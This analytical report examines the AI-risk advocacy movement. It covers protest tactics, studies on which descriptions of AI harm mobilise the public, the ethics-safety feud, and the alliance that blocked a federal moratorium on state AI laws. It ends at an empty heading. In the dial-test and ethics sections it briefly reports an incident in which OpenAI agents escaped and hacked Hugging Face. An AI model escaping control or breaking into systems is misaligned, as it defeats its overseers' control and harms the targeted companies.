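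On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. The arrest does not establish his guilt or motive. Reports that the suspect had posted on PauseAI's public chat server drew attention to the organisation, which said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Others who work on AI risk also condemned the attack, while many people on social media celebrated it.

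Established groups have also distanced themselves from violent language. The Center for AI Safety had earlier hired John Sherman, a television producer, as its director of public engagement. It parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would want to shut the laboratories down.

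People disagree about whether a larger movement would make violence more or less likely. Some fear that if enough people hear that AI will kill everyone, someone will decide that violence is justified. Transformer argues that organising gives frightened people something better to do, and that decades of dire warnings about the climate haven't led to the attacks on oil executives one would expect if that fear were right. Both arguments are plausible, and a few incidents can't settle the matter. PauseAI UK's surge in membership and the letter from 70 parliamentarians both came five months after the attack, so it didn't visibly stop the movement from growing, though the movement might have grown faster without it.

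### Studies of disruptive protest

The radical flank effect is the way a movement's most extreme groups help or hurt its moderate ones. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Simpson, Willer and Feinberg ran two online experiments on animal rights and climate change, with 2,772 people. Participants supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, because the moderates then looked less extreme. Radical demands alone didn't have this effect. If the same is true of AI, Stop AI's blockades might make PauseAI look more reasonable, but its call for a permanent ban would not.

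Evidence from real protests is similar but less certain. *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (Ostarek and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of about 1,400 people in Britain, taken before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. But the study had no comparison group, and a United Nations climate summit was taking place at the same time.

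Social Change Lab describes a similar case in Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the group, and the group itself said it had failed. Yet insulation got far more attention, and more moderate groups then won policy changes.

Extreme protests may help a movement's moderates but hurt the movement as a whole. Extreme protests such as blocking a highway get noticed, but *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) found that they make people identify less with the protesters and support their movement less.

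*Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, by Vandeweerdt and a co-author, reports a recent British trial that measured both sides of the dilemma. The researchers collected mainstream news articles about disruptive environmental protests over a two-year period and picked 100 at random, with more widely read articles more likely to be chosen. They gave each article to about 26 people, then compared the 2,573 readers with 649 people who hadn't read one.

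| | Without an article | Change among readers |
|---|---|---|
| Named the environment as one of Britain's top problems | 13% | up 13 points |
| Supported three environmental policies, on average | 47% | up 3 points |
| Saw themselves as environmentalists | 54% | down 5 points |
| Concern about climate change | not given | no measurable effect |
| Intention to act | not given | no measurable effect |

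The first change is large but probably the least durable. People who have just read about the environment will naturally be thinking about it, and the researchers accept that salience fluctuates more than other attitudes. The policy result matters more but is less certain. With groups of this size, the margin of error on a simple difference between two percentages is about 4 points, so a 3-point gain presumably counts as significant only because of a finer scale or a statistical adjustment. The results are preliminary, and the trial left out video and social media.

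The authors lean towards thinking the protests did more good than harm, because support for a policy affects politicians more directly than whether people call themselves environmentalists. Of the twelve colleagues they asked, six leaned the same way, one thought the loss of environmentalist identity mattered more, and five found it too uncertain to say. British opinion on the environment moved in the wrong direction overall during the same two years, so any benefit from the protests was too small to reverse the trend.

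None of these studies supports violence. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) examined black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s. It found that white voters who lived near nonviolent protests became more likely to vote Democratic, while those near violent protests became less likely to. The shift near violent protests was probably large enough to give Richard Nixon the presidency in 1968.

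### Would AI protests have the same effect?

British readers had known about climate change for decades, and about half of them already considered themselves environmentalists. Hardly anyone has a comparable identity to lose over AI, so disruptive protest might do the AI cause less harm, and campaigners have more room to raise the subject's salience. But someone who knows nothing about superintelligence may judge the whole cause by one photograph of protesters blocking a door, whereas someone who has cared about the climate for years won't change their mind because a protest held up traffic.

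The policies differ too. In the trial, nearly half of the people who read no article already supported measures such as phasing out new petrol cars, which had been government policy. Protest may have reminded readers of something they half agreed with. It can't do that for a treaty on training runs that they have never heard of. (Which descriptions of the risk people respond to is a question for other experiments.)

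Targets also matter. Just Stop Oil and Insulate Britain held up ordinary commuters. Stop AI blocks the entrance to the company it objects to, which should annoy fewer people and make the reason for the protest more obvious. It also gets less coverage, whereas the researchers in the British trial showed coverage to every reader.

The positive radical flank effect depends on the public recognising a moderate group and being able to tell it apart from the radicals. Friends of the Earth had been well known in Britain for half a century before climate protesters blocked the M25. Few voters could name a moderate organisation that works on catastrophic AI risk or explain how it differs from Stop AI. Until they can, the studies give AI campaigners little reason to expect a blockade to help any group other than the one staging it.

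## Which descriptions of AI risk move the public?

Campaigners have to decide which danger to talk about, whether they are briefing a legislator or holding a placard outside a company's office. An advocate of mandatory testing, for example, could present it as protection for teenagers who confide in chatbots, for workers whose jobs AI might take, or for humanity as a whole. Researchers have tested which descriptions work best, but their results are hard to compare because a message can succeed in four different ways:

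- It can raise concern, so that people worry more about AI.
- It can raise support for a policy, such as mandatory testing.
- It can make people more willing to act, for example to say that they would sign a petition.
- It can get people to act.

Success at one of these doesn't guarantee success at the next. Someone convinced that AI will kill everyone may decide that petitions are pointless, while someone mildly annoyed about a data centre may drive to a town meeting.

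Tests of messages about AI risk seldom measure whether people take real action, such as signing a petition. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a study of 14,779 British adults on subjects other than AI risk, shows how to measure opinion and action separately. Participants rated their support for a petition on a seven-point scale before and after talking to a chatbot. The survey then opened the real petition, which they could sign by entering their name and email address.

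### What people already think

Most people tell pollsters they are worried about AI. According to King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work, study finds* (2026), seven in ten British people worry about AI's economic effects and one in five think it will cause civil unrest. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that 60 percent worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57 percent about its effect on jobs. Only 31 percent were confident that AI would benefit humanity.

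Women and people on lower incomes were more worried than average. Trippenbach and colleagues think many people see AI as one more part of a system that already works against them. In a focus group for Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass*, a former teacher in Lancashire said, "It's for those people up there, it's not for us."

People also agree with warnings about extinction when they read them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a July 2023 poll in which 70 percent of 1,001 American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement. But few people name AI unprompted. When another survey asked British adults for the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century, only about 9 percent mentioned AI. Climate change came first at 58 percent, followed by nuclear weapons at 42 percent and pandemics at 37 percent.

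Modest AI regulation is already popular. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology founder on the forum LessWrong, cites polls in which 89 percent of British people wanted an independent AI regulator with real powers, and 80 percent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. But AI lacks salience, or importance to voters compared with other issues. In Seismic's survey, it ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Politicians can safely ignore an opinion that nobody votes on, so campaigners need messages that make AI matter more to voters as well as win their agreement.

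### Choosing between messages

In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 American adults. The messages covered six themes, with three on each: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from giving every message the same high mark.

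Jobs did best on average. Children also did well, and the three messages about them got the most consistent scores. Weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, while inequality, mental health and existential risk all did worse, with existential risk last. (The average for mental health was low mainly because of one message about a chatbot therapist. Without it, people picked mental health as best and worst about equally often.)

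Trump voters and the oldest respondents found messages about weapons of mass destruction built with AI's help particularly compelling, a result that deserves more attention than it has had. Such weapons could also cause a catastrophe, so the test is evidence against talking about extinction, but not against every warning of mass death.

Existential risk ranked last or second to last among the six themes in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The abstract therefore overstates the result when it describes existential risk as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

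The scores also only compare the messages with each other. Every question produces a winner and a loser, so some messages must score badly even if all 18 would have moved people to act, and the scores could look the same if none would have. Nobody in the test signed anything, and there was no comparison group that saw no messages.

People are also poor judges of what will move them. Working with Extinction Rebellion, Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (*Tell don't ask*, 2026) tested climate advertisements on more than 350,000 Facebook users in three British cities. People had told the researchers that a gentle, polite message would motivate them. But according to LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, urgent instructions combined with pictures of climate damage got the best results. An AI message that people rank last might likewise do better as a real advertisement.

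Even messages about jobs, the winning theme, may not lead to political action. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people who worried about their jobs rarely saw the problem as political. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position, so a frightening message about jobs might lead them to take a course rather than sign a petition.

### The Social Change Lab trial

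A British trial came closer to measuring action. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, the organisation that studies protest, had 3,467 British adults read about AI harms and then measured their willingness to act. It assigned people at random and registered its plan in advance, which made it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives these scores from the lab's index:

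| Harm | Score |
|---|---|
| Environmental harms | 100 |
| Job loss | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The index compares the harms with one another and gives the most mobilising one a score of 100, so extinction's 14 doesn't mean that 14 percent of people were willing to act. Suppose that zero stands for people who read nothing, and that 20 percent of them would act. If reading about the environment raised this to 30 percent and reading about extinction raised it to 21.4 percent, extinction would score 14, because its increase of 1.4 points is 14 percent of the environment's 10. Extinction would also score 14 if the figures were 21 percent and 20.14 percent, a difference too small to matter to a campaigner. The ranking is informative, but the scores alone don't show whether the gap between first and last is large or trivial.

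By the end of the trial, over a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Signing is an action, but an easy one for people already at a computer answering questions about AI. The figure also covers all participants, so it doesn't show that people who read about the environment signed more often than people who read about extinction. The lab's funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support, planned for eight groups. If the trial kept that number, each group had about 430 people, and signing rates in two groups would have to differ by roughly 6 percentage points to stand out from chance.

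Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more likely to act over harms that were happening now and over harms to others they felt responsible for. These findings don't establish what causes people to act, however. People who are already politically active may get angry more easily, in which case making other people angry wouldn't turn them into activists.

Extinction came last in both the British trial and the American test, which used different methods, so this is the best-supported finding about AI messages so far. Jobs came first in the American test but well behind the environment in the British trial. The American test had no environmental theme, and jobs might not have come first if it had. British readers may also have responded to the environmental message because they already cared about the environment. Such people would be easy to recruit for a campaign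 about data centres but might have little interest in the AI systems inside them.

Both studies come from organisations with a stake in the subject. Two of the American test's four authors work for Seismic, and their paper argues for mobilising the public. Seismic's own survey had already found jobs and relationships promising, and the test confirmed part of that. Social Change Lab proposed to advise at least two AI advocacy groups on messaging, and its founder used to work with Extinction Rebellion. These ties don't show that the results are wrong, and advocates who fear extinction gain nothing by finding that their main warning does badly. But *Messages, frames and messengers*, a communications specialist's survey of the field, found no neutral body that tests AI messages and shares the results with everyone, as the charity Climate Outreach does for climate change.

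### Why extinction might be a hard sell

Trippenbach and colleagues propose three psychological barriers:

- People avoid thinking about their own death. In a body of research called terror management theory, reminders of death make people defensive and more attached to what they already believe. A title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* might therefore catch their attention and then make them dismiss the argument.
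- People underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic.
- People remember and engage with information that relates to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

(*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives a different third barrier, that a story in which everyone dies has no survivor to root for. This is an interesting idea, but it isn't in the paper the post credits for it.)

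Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of these effects for AI. Some of their data fit the explanations badly. News stories about teenagers who killed themselves after using chatbots also remind people of death, yet they produced far more online searches than AI extinction did. Messages about children came second even among people without children, so a danger can move people without threatening their own families.

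Nuclear war is also an awkward case. Trippenbach and colleagues say that the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed the destruction of American cities, successfully mobilised the public. They explain this exception by noting that viewers knew about Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War. If they are right, people can face a warning of mass death once something similar has happened.

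### A warning or an incident?

The research firm Engagious reached a similar conclusion in the summer of 2026. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people listen to a script and turn a dial to show how they feel about each part.

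In late July the script gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of OpenAI's agents escaping and hacking Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that they no longer dismissed future dangers as scaremongering.

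The result is plausible, since a warning from someone who sells the product invites suspicion and an actual attack is harder to dismiss. But the tests can't show that the incident made the difference, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script. The August version acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising. Either change might have made listeners more receptive.

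The groups were probably also too small for precise comparisons. Engagious doesn't report how many people took part. If each of the four groups had ten members, a common size, each round had 40 people. The share who found a message convincing would then have to change by about 22 percentage points between rounds to rule out chance. A proper test would randomly assign several hundred people in the same week to hear one of two scripts that differed only in the passage about the executives or the incident.

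Another of the firm's findings may matter more to campaigners. In July people supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. The policies were:

- government testing of AI systems
- compulsory incident reports
- an off switch for emergencies
- stronger export controls on chips
- freedom for states to pass their own laws if Congress does nothing
- more local control over data centres

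Conservatives liked these specific measures better than "more regulation" in general. For policies like these, campaigners may not need to convince anyone that extinction is possible. None of the six was a pause or a ban, though, and someone who thinks AI is merely annoying has little reason to support stopping it. (Some conservative men did worry that American rules would leave China free to continue, and most of them supported a binding international agreement.)

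Engagious also tested an optimistic script that argued against regulation, and participants disbelieved many of its promises about health, food and the economy. This result offers advocates little reassurance, because the industry can afford to write a better script.

### Stories, fear and an hour of argument

Advocates may not always need a real incident to tell a compelling story. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a study on the Effective Altruism Forum, had people from an online panel read stories about victims of AI. The most compelling story, about one person harmed by a nerve agent that an AI had designed, was invented, while the others came from news reports. This doesn't contradict the Engagious result, because one especially gruesome story may beat several dull true ones.

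*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* suggests that the choice of victim affected concern only through how vivid the story seemed. However, it is inconsistent about which kind of victim worked better. The text recommends a single identifiable person, while one chart's caption describes those stories as less vivid than stories about groups. The advice to be vivid is therefore safer than the advice to write about one victim. Vivid messages can still fail, as the chatbot therapist message did in the American test.

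*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* tested the effect of a message's tone on 1,200 Americans, randomly divided into four groups. Three groups each read a different article explaining that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control, and the fourth served as a comparison. One article was frightening, one was hopeful about efforts to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope. Fear seems to have been an important driver of people's responses, which included support for regulation and interest in learning more. But the experiment used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles might explain the results. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* gives nearly the opposite advice, recommending that communicators move away from stories of inevitable harm. The advice is meant to build support for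 AI that serves the public, so it might not suit a campaign for a ban.

All these tests use short texts or scripts. Kestin and Soares measured how people respond to hearing the argument for an hour. In March 2026 Soares spoke at Harvard University for about 13 minutes about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed the same survey before and after.

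Survey respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. They chose from ranges, such as 40–60 percent and 60–80 percent, so the rise in the median answer from 50 to 70 percent was a move of only one range. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Fifty-four people gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one the second time and 6 gave a lower one.

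People who had heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates most. Nine of the 15 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. So a long conversation seems able to make newcomers worry about extinction, even though a one-line message about it performs badly.

The evidence for this is weak. The audience had chosen to attend, and before the talk 93 percent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. There was no comparison group, and people who have just heard a speaker may give the answer he would like. Soares, who gave the talk, also co-wrote the study. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits. They measured only beliefs and priorities, not whether anyone in the audience later wrote to Congress.

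The briefings in Parliament are better evidence that a longer argument can work, since nearly half of the members who met ControlAI then signed a public warning about extinction. But a campaign can't spend an hour with every voter, though it can brief every member of a legislature in a few years.

### Has concern about losing control halved?

Some advocates believe warnings about extinction have already failed. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* attributes to Seismic a finding that public concern about loss of control fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for Seismic, say this concern has held steady at around 60 percent. They cite the British government's 2023 international survey and Seismic's own 2025 survey.

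The second account is more credible because it comes from Seismic's own staff and identifies the surveys. The post gives no question wording for either percentage. To show that concern had halved, pollsters would have to ask similar people the same question twice. Seismic's survey took place in June 2025, so the earlier figure probably comes from another organisation's poll. Even if nobody had changed their mind, 67 percent of people in one survey could easily say that AI might escape human control, while 36 percent in another say that this is among their main worries.

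Calling concern "steady" also overstates the evidence, which is two different polls taken two years apart. They give no good reason to think that concern collapsed, but they can't rule out a modest rise or fall. Both were finished before the incidents of 2026.

### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

Critics who focus on present harms complain instead that warnings of extinction draw attention away from damage AI already does, a claim known as the distraction hypothesis. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested it in three experiments on 10,800 people between February and June 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

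Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. Another read about AI's immediate risks, a third read about its benefits, and a comparison group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* so that only their content would differ.

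People then rated various outcomes on whether AI could cause them, how likely they were within ten years, and how serious they would be. The table shows how the ratings of people who had read about existential risk differed from those of people who had read nothing. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after a correction for the large number of comparisons.

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
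|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause a catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI can cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Seriousness of immediate harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made catastrophe seem more possible, but they didn't consistently reduce worry about immediate harms. In the first experiment, that worry rose slightly. The only support for the distraction hypothesis came from the second experiment, where worry about immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on the ten-point scale, narrowly missing significance after the correction. The fall didn't reappear in the larger third experiment, whose published figures make a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. In all the groups, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

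This is good evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which people who start worrying about extinction stop worrying about bias or misinformation. But even if the public worries about both, funders and legislators have limited money and time, and warnings about extinction could lead them to spend less of it on present harms. Researchers would have to study grants, hearings and legislation to find out. Present harms might even get more money and time than before if the warnings make AI a bigger subject overall.

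News coverage raises a similar problem. A newspaper that puts extinction on its front page may leave out an article about biased hiring software that might have worried readers. Comparing people who read about extinction with people who read nothing doesn't measure the effect of losing that article, even if it shows that the extinction story itself did no harm.

Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rank the risks and gave them a chance to support a petition for responsible AI. Those measures come closer to a real choice between priorities, but the article's main text doesn't report the results. Its findings therefore cover only what people thought right after reading a few headlines.

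### Mobilised for what?

The message tests seem to favour talking about jobs, children and the environment. Advocates who fear catastrophe can reply that a message succeeds only if it leads to policies that make a catastrophe less likely. Someone who joins a campaign because a data centre uses too much water may leave once the company agrees to recycle it, and someone who joins to protect children may be satisfied with an age check.

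Suppose a message about the environment recruits seven people for every one recruited by a message about extinction, which is roughly what Social Change Lab's scores would mean if they were proportional to the number of recruits. The extinction message is still more useful if the law its recruits want does more than seven times as much to prevent a catastrophe as the law the environmental recruits want. This assumes that each recruit adds the same amount of pressure, but a politician may ignore 100 letters and respond to 700.

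Trippenbach and colleagues expect the two aims to overlap. They suggest that governments might require safety tests before release, independent audits, transparency and legal liability to prevent chatbots from encouraging suicide. An agency that employed testers and had access to unreleased models could later check the same models for dangerous hacking skills. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that campaigns could instead win only parental controls or content warnings, which would calm the public without giving regulators any new ability to deal with catastrophic risk.

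Britain's Online Safety Act is an encouraging precedent for the strategy in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* of starting with present harms. The Act followed the death of Molly Russell, a teenager to whom Instagram had shown harmful content, and grew into a broad law that now also covers AI chatbots. But it expanded from one kind of online harm to others, and it hasn't given anybody the power to stop a company from training a dangerous model. The post itself calls the step from present harms to controlling frontier AI its least proven claim.

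The choice of demand may therefore matter more than the choice of opening message. A campaign about children does something about catastrophic risk if it asks for independent testing, which a warning label would not do even if the campaign for it were about extinction. The script Engagious recommends is meant to connect present harms to catastrophic risk by starting with jobs and children, moving on to the Hugging Face attack and future catastrophes, and ending with specific laws. It seemed to work over a single session, but nobody has yet followed people recruited through present harms for a year to see whether they also come to support limits on superintelligence.

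## How do groups with different priorities come to act together?

Advocates who fear a catastrophe can form alliances with the organisations already trusted by people who worry about jobs, children or data centres. They don't have to persuade all of those people to fear a catastrophe too. Such alliances looked unlikely in 2023, because the two groups of researchers who worried most about AI were attacking each other in public.

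### The quarrel between ethics and safety

Researchers in AI ethics study present harms such as biased software, while researchers in AI safety study how people might lose control of advanced systems. The dispute between them intensified in March 2023, when ethics researchers complained that the Future of Life Institute's pause letter focused on speculative risks and ignored the harm companies were already doing. Bristow and colleagues collected each side's complaints because stereotypes about the two camps affect who trusts whom. They withheld some references to protect individuals, which suggests that the dispute had become bitter.

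Part of the dispute was about evidence. Ethics researchers said that their opponents never explained how AI would kill everyone, put probabilities on catastrophes without data, and drew poor analogies with nuclear weapons. Safety researchers replied that their critics offered insults, such as calling language models "spicy autocorrect", instead of arguments. They added that AI's abilities were growing unpredictably and that nobody knew how to make an advanced system share human goals. If so, they argued, working only on bias would do nothing to prevent a disaster. The ethics researchers had a good point about the probabilities, which still have little evidence behind them. But "spicy autocorrect" is a poor description of AI agents that broke into another company's computers in 2026.

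Money and influence caused more resentment. Ethics researchers saw a well-organised rival recruiting students, placing sympathisers in government and attracting funding, while some of their own colleagues had lost their jobs for criticising the companies that employed them. They also objected that the people who claimed to speak for humanity were mostly affluent, highly educated white men. The linguist Emily Bender argued that such people worry about extinction because AI is unlikely to hurt them unless it hurts everyone else first. Some safety researchers dispute that their field had more resources. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on distraction measured what readers thought, not who got grants or jobs, so they don't settle this dispute.

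Some critics go further and trace the whole field of AI safety to the Extropians and, through them, to eugenics. Safety researchers call this unfair. They are right that a danger deserves attention regardless of what else the first people to notice it believed, but the history makes it reasonable to ask whose future the researchers have in mind.

### Does talk of extinction serve the companies?

The most damaging charge is that warnings of extinction help the companies said to be causing the danger. Bristow and colleagues list several ways this could happen. The warnings make a company's products sound powerful, which attracts investors and staff. They let executives present themselves to legislators as the only people who understand the threat. They can lead to rules that small competitors can't afford to follow, and they draw attention away from disputes about copyright, privacy and surveillance.

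Advocates could help the industry in these ways without ever taking its money. But the charge that they help it has no bearing on whether the danger is real, just as burglary is a real risk even though alarm companies profit from talk of it.

The claim that leading companies want strict rules to shut out small rivals has held up worst. If they did, they should have welcomed California's SB 1047, which covered only the most expensive models, but they opposed it. In 2025 much of the industry lobbied to stop states from regulating AI at all. The claim about investors is harder to dismiss, because a company that says its technology might end the world also implies that the technology might be worth a great deal.

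According to Bristow and colleagues, some ethics researchers want safety researchers to admit that talk of extinction benefits the companies, whether or not the fear is justified. Safety researchers could concede this without giving up any of their arguments, and doing so would probably harm them less than another year of feuding.

Safety and ethics researchers disagree less than one would expect from the insults they trade. Safety researchers think that if AI keeps advancing, somebody will eventually build systems that people can't control, while ethics researchers think the chance of this is negligible in the foreseeable future. In deciding whom to protect first, safety researchers tend to count everyone, including future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to people who are already disadvantaged. But both groups blame competition between companies and weak accountability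 for much of the danger, both worry that bad design choices made now will be hard to reverse, and they often support the same laws.

### Four reasons to cooperate

Groups can work together without settling any of these questions. They usually do so for one or more of four reasons, each with its own weakness.

| Reason | How it works | When it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| A shared opponent | Groups try to stop the same proposal, each because of what it would lose | The opponent gives up, or offers one group a separate deal |
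| A shared demand | Groups want the same policy but disagree about why | Circumstances change and the policy no longer suits all of them |
| An exchange of support | Each group backs demands it cares less about and gets help with its own | One group gets what it wanted and stops helping |
| A shared diagnosis | Groups blame different harms on the same cause, such as a few companies having too much power | They have to choose which harm to tackle first |

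Lawyers call a shared demand of this kind an "incompletely theorized agreement". Cass Sunstein, the critic of the precautionary principle, developed the idea to explain how judges who disagree about the purpose of a law can still agree on a verdict. Stix and Maas applied it to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They thought such agreements made sense when a dispute was unlikely to be resolved soon and the practical problem was urgent. Their most famous example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which countries accepted without agreeing on where rights come from.

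Rules against AI-generated disinformation could work the same way. Someone worried about the next election would support them, and so would someone who thinks a society that can't agree on basic facts will handle advanced AI badly. Stix and Maas also point to military AI, where campaigners with near-term worries had already worked for years with those whose worries were long-term.

They warn that division can do harm. In 2003 a public feud between the nanotechnology researchers Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley reduced their field to a caricature, and its researchers missed a chance to interest politicians in developing the technology responsibly. By contrast, the scientists who opposed anti-missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s kept to a common position and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. Two examples can't show that unity caused the difference, and powerful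 governments had their own reasons to be interested in arms control.

Stix and Maas acknowledge weaknesses in these agreements. Allies who never discuss their reasons won't know in advance which new questions will divide them. If they agree on a policy too early, they may also cut short discussion that would have led to a better one. The worst result is agreement on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which hides the disagreement without producing a law. Stix and Maas therefore recommend keeping to specific policies that somebody could carry out.

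They were writing for scholars who broadly wanted AI to go well. The alliances that followed brought together people who agreed about far less.

### The fight over state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Senate rules allow only fiscal measures in such bills, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the ban as a condition for receiving federal money. This backfired, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025). Opponents warned that states with AI laws could lose their share of a $42 billion broadband fund and a new $500 million for AI, which gave rural-state senators with no opinion about AI a reason to dislike the ban.

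Opposition to the moratorium was very broad. Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, listed 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, and think tanks from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress among its opponents (*Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*). CalMatters (2025) also reported opposition from the Teamsters union, the civil rights organisation NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals. Parents whose children had died after being harmed online also wrote to Congress. One of them, Megan Garcia, has sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself.

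These groups opposed the ban for different reasons. According to the Associated Press' *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill’s ban*, many conservatives distrusted technology companies because they believed social media had silenced them during the pandemic, and others objected to Washington overruling states. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect children and country musicians. People who feared losing control of AI wanted states to remain free to pass laws addressing that risk. *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*, a post on LessWrong, criticized Blackburn for worrying about the wrong dangers, such as child safety, but agreed completely with her that Congress shouldn't stop states from regulating AI when it wasn't doing so itself.

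Cruz nearly split the alliance by offering Blackburn a deal. Over the last weekend of June they agreed to cut the ban to five years and to exempt child safety laws and Tennessee's law against using AI to copy musicians' voices. But *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports critics' objection that the ban would still have affected any state rule that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The exemptions might therefore have protected very little.

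On Monday morning the conservative lawyer Mike Davis went on Steve Bannon's programme to attack the deal. By Davis's count, which Nguyen reports in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, 3,000 people then contacted their senators 9,000 times. That averages only 90 contacts per senator, but they came on the day of the vote, from an audience that Republican politicians need. Bannon also phoned Blackburn and offered his listeners' support if she abandoned the deal. She abandoned it that evening and proposed removing the whole ban, with the Democrat Maria Cantwell as co-sponsor.

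Bannon and Davis claimed credit for the victory, and a lobbyist for the Future of Life Institute told Nguyen that their account was basically accurate. Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had persuaded her. Others also helped, since Cantwell had campaigned against the ban for weeks and children's groups had attacked the deal as soon as they saw it.

The 99–1 vote makes the alliance look stronger than it was. Nguyen reports that the Senate was unofficially tied at 50–50 once Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul had joined the Democrats, and that Susan Collins then made a majority. Most other Republicans seem to have changed sides only when the ban was already doomed and President Trump had declined to defend it. So four Republican votes decided the outcome, and left-wing groups would have struggled to win those on their own. Cruz blamed the defeat on China, a teachers' union leader and "radical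 left-wing groups", among others. That explanation was unlikely to persuade senators whose own Republican governors had written to oppose the ban.

The allies agreed only that states should keep their power to regulate AI. They didn't say how states should use it or what a federal law should contain. This made the alliance easy to revive. When Republican leaders tried to put a similar ban into the annual defence bill that autumn, the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) voted by a supermajority to oppose it, citing faulty facial recognition, deepfakes and teenage suicides. According to MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, more than 290 state legislators signed a letter against it, and faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers sent their own letters.

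Congressional leaders gave up on the moratorium on AI regulation in early December. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* credited an alliance of child-safety groups, Trump supporters, socialists and AI safety advocates. *AI Regulation Moratorium Fails to Pass Senate NDAA* (2025), from the conservative Christian site The Washington Stand, credited "a coalition of Republicans". The groups didn't have to share a platform or a set of reasons, so each could tell its own supporters that they had won.

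After opponents blocked the moratorium on state AI laws in Congress, President Trump pursued the same aim by executive order. StateScoop's *State AI law moratorium omitted from 2026 defense bill* (2025) reported that he was already preparing the order, and he signed it that month. It directed officials to list state laws for the attorney general to challenge, and again put states' broadband money at risk. Bargaining over preemption has continued since.

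### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

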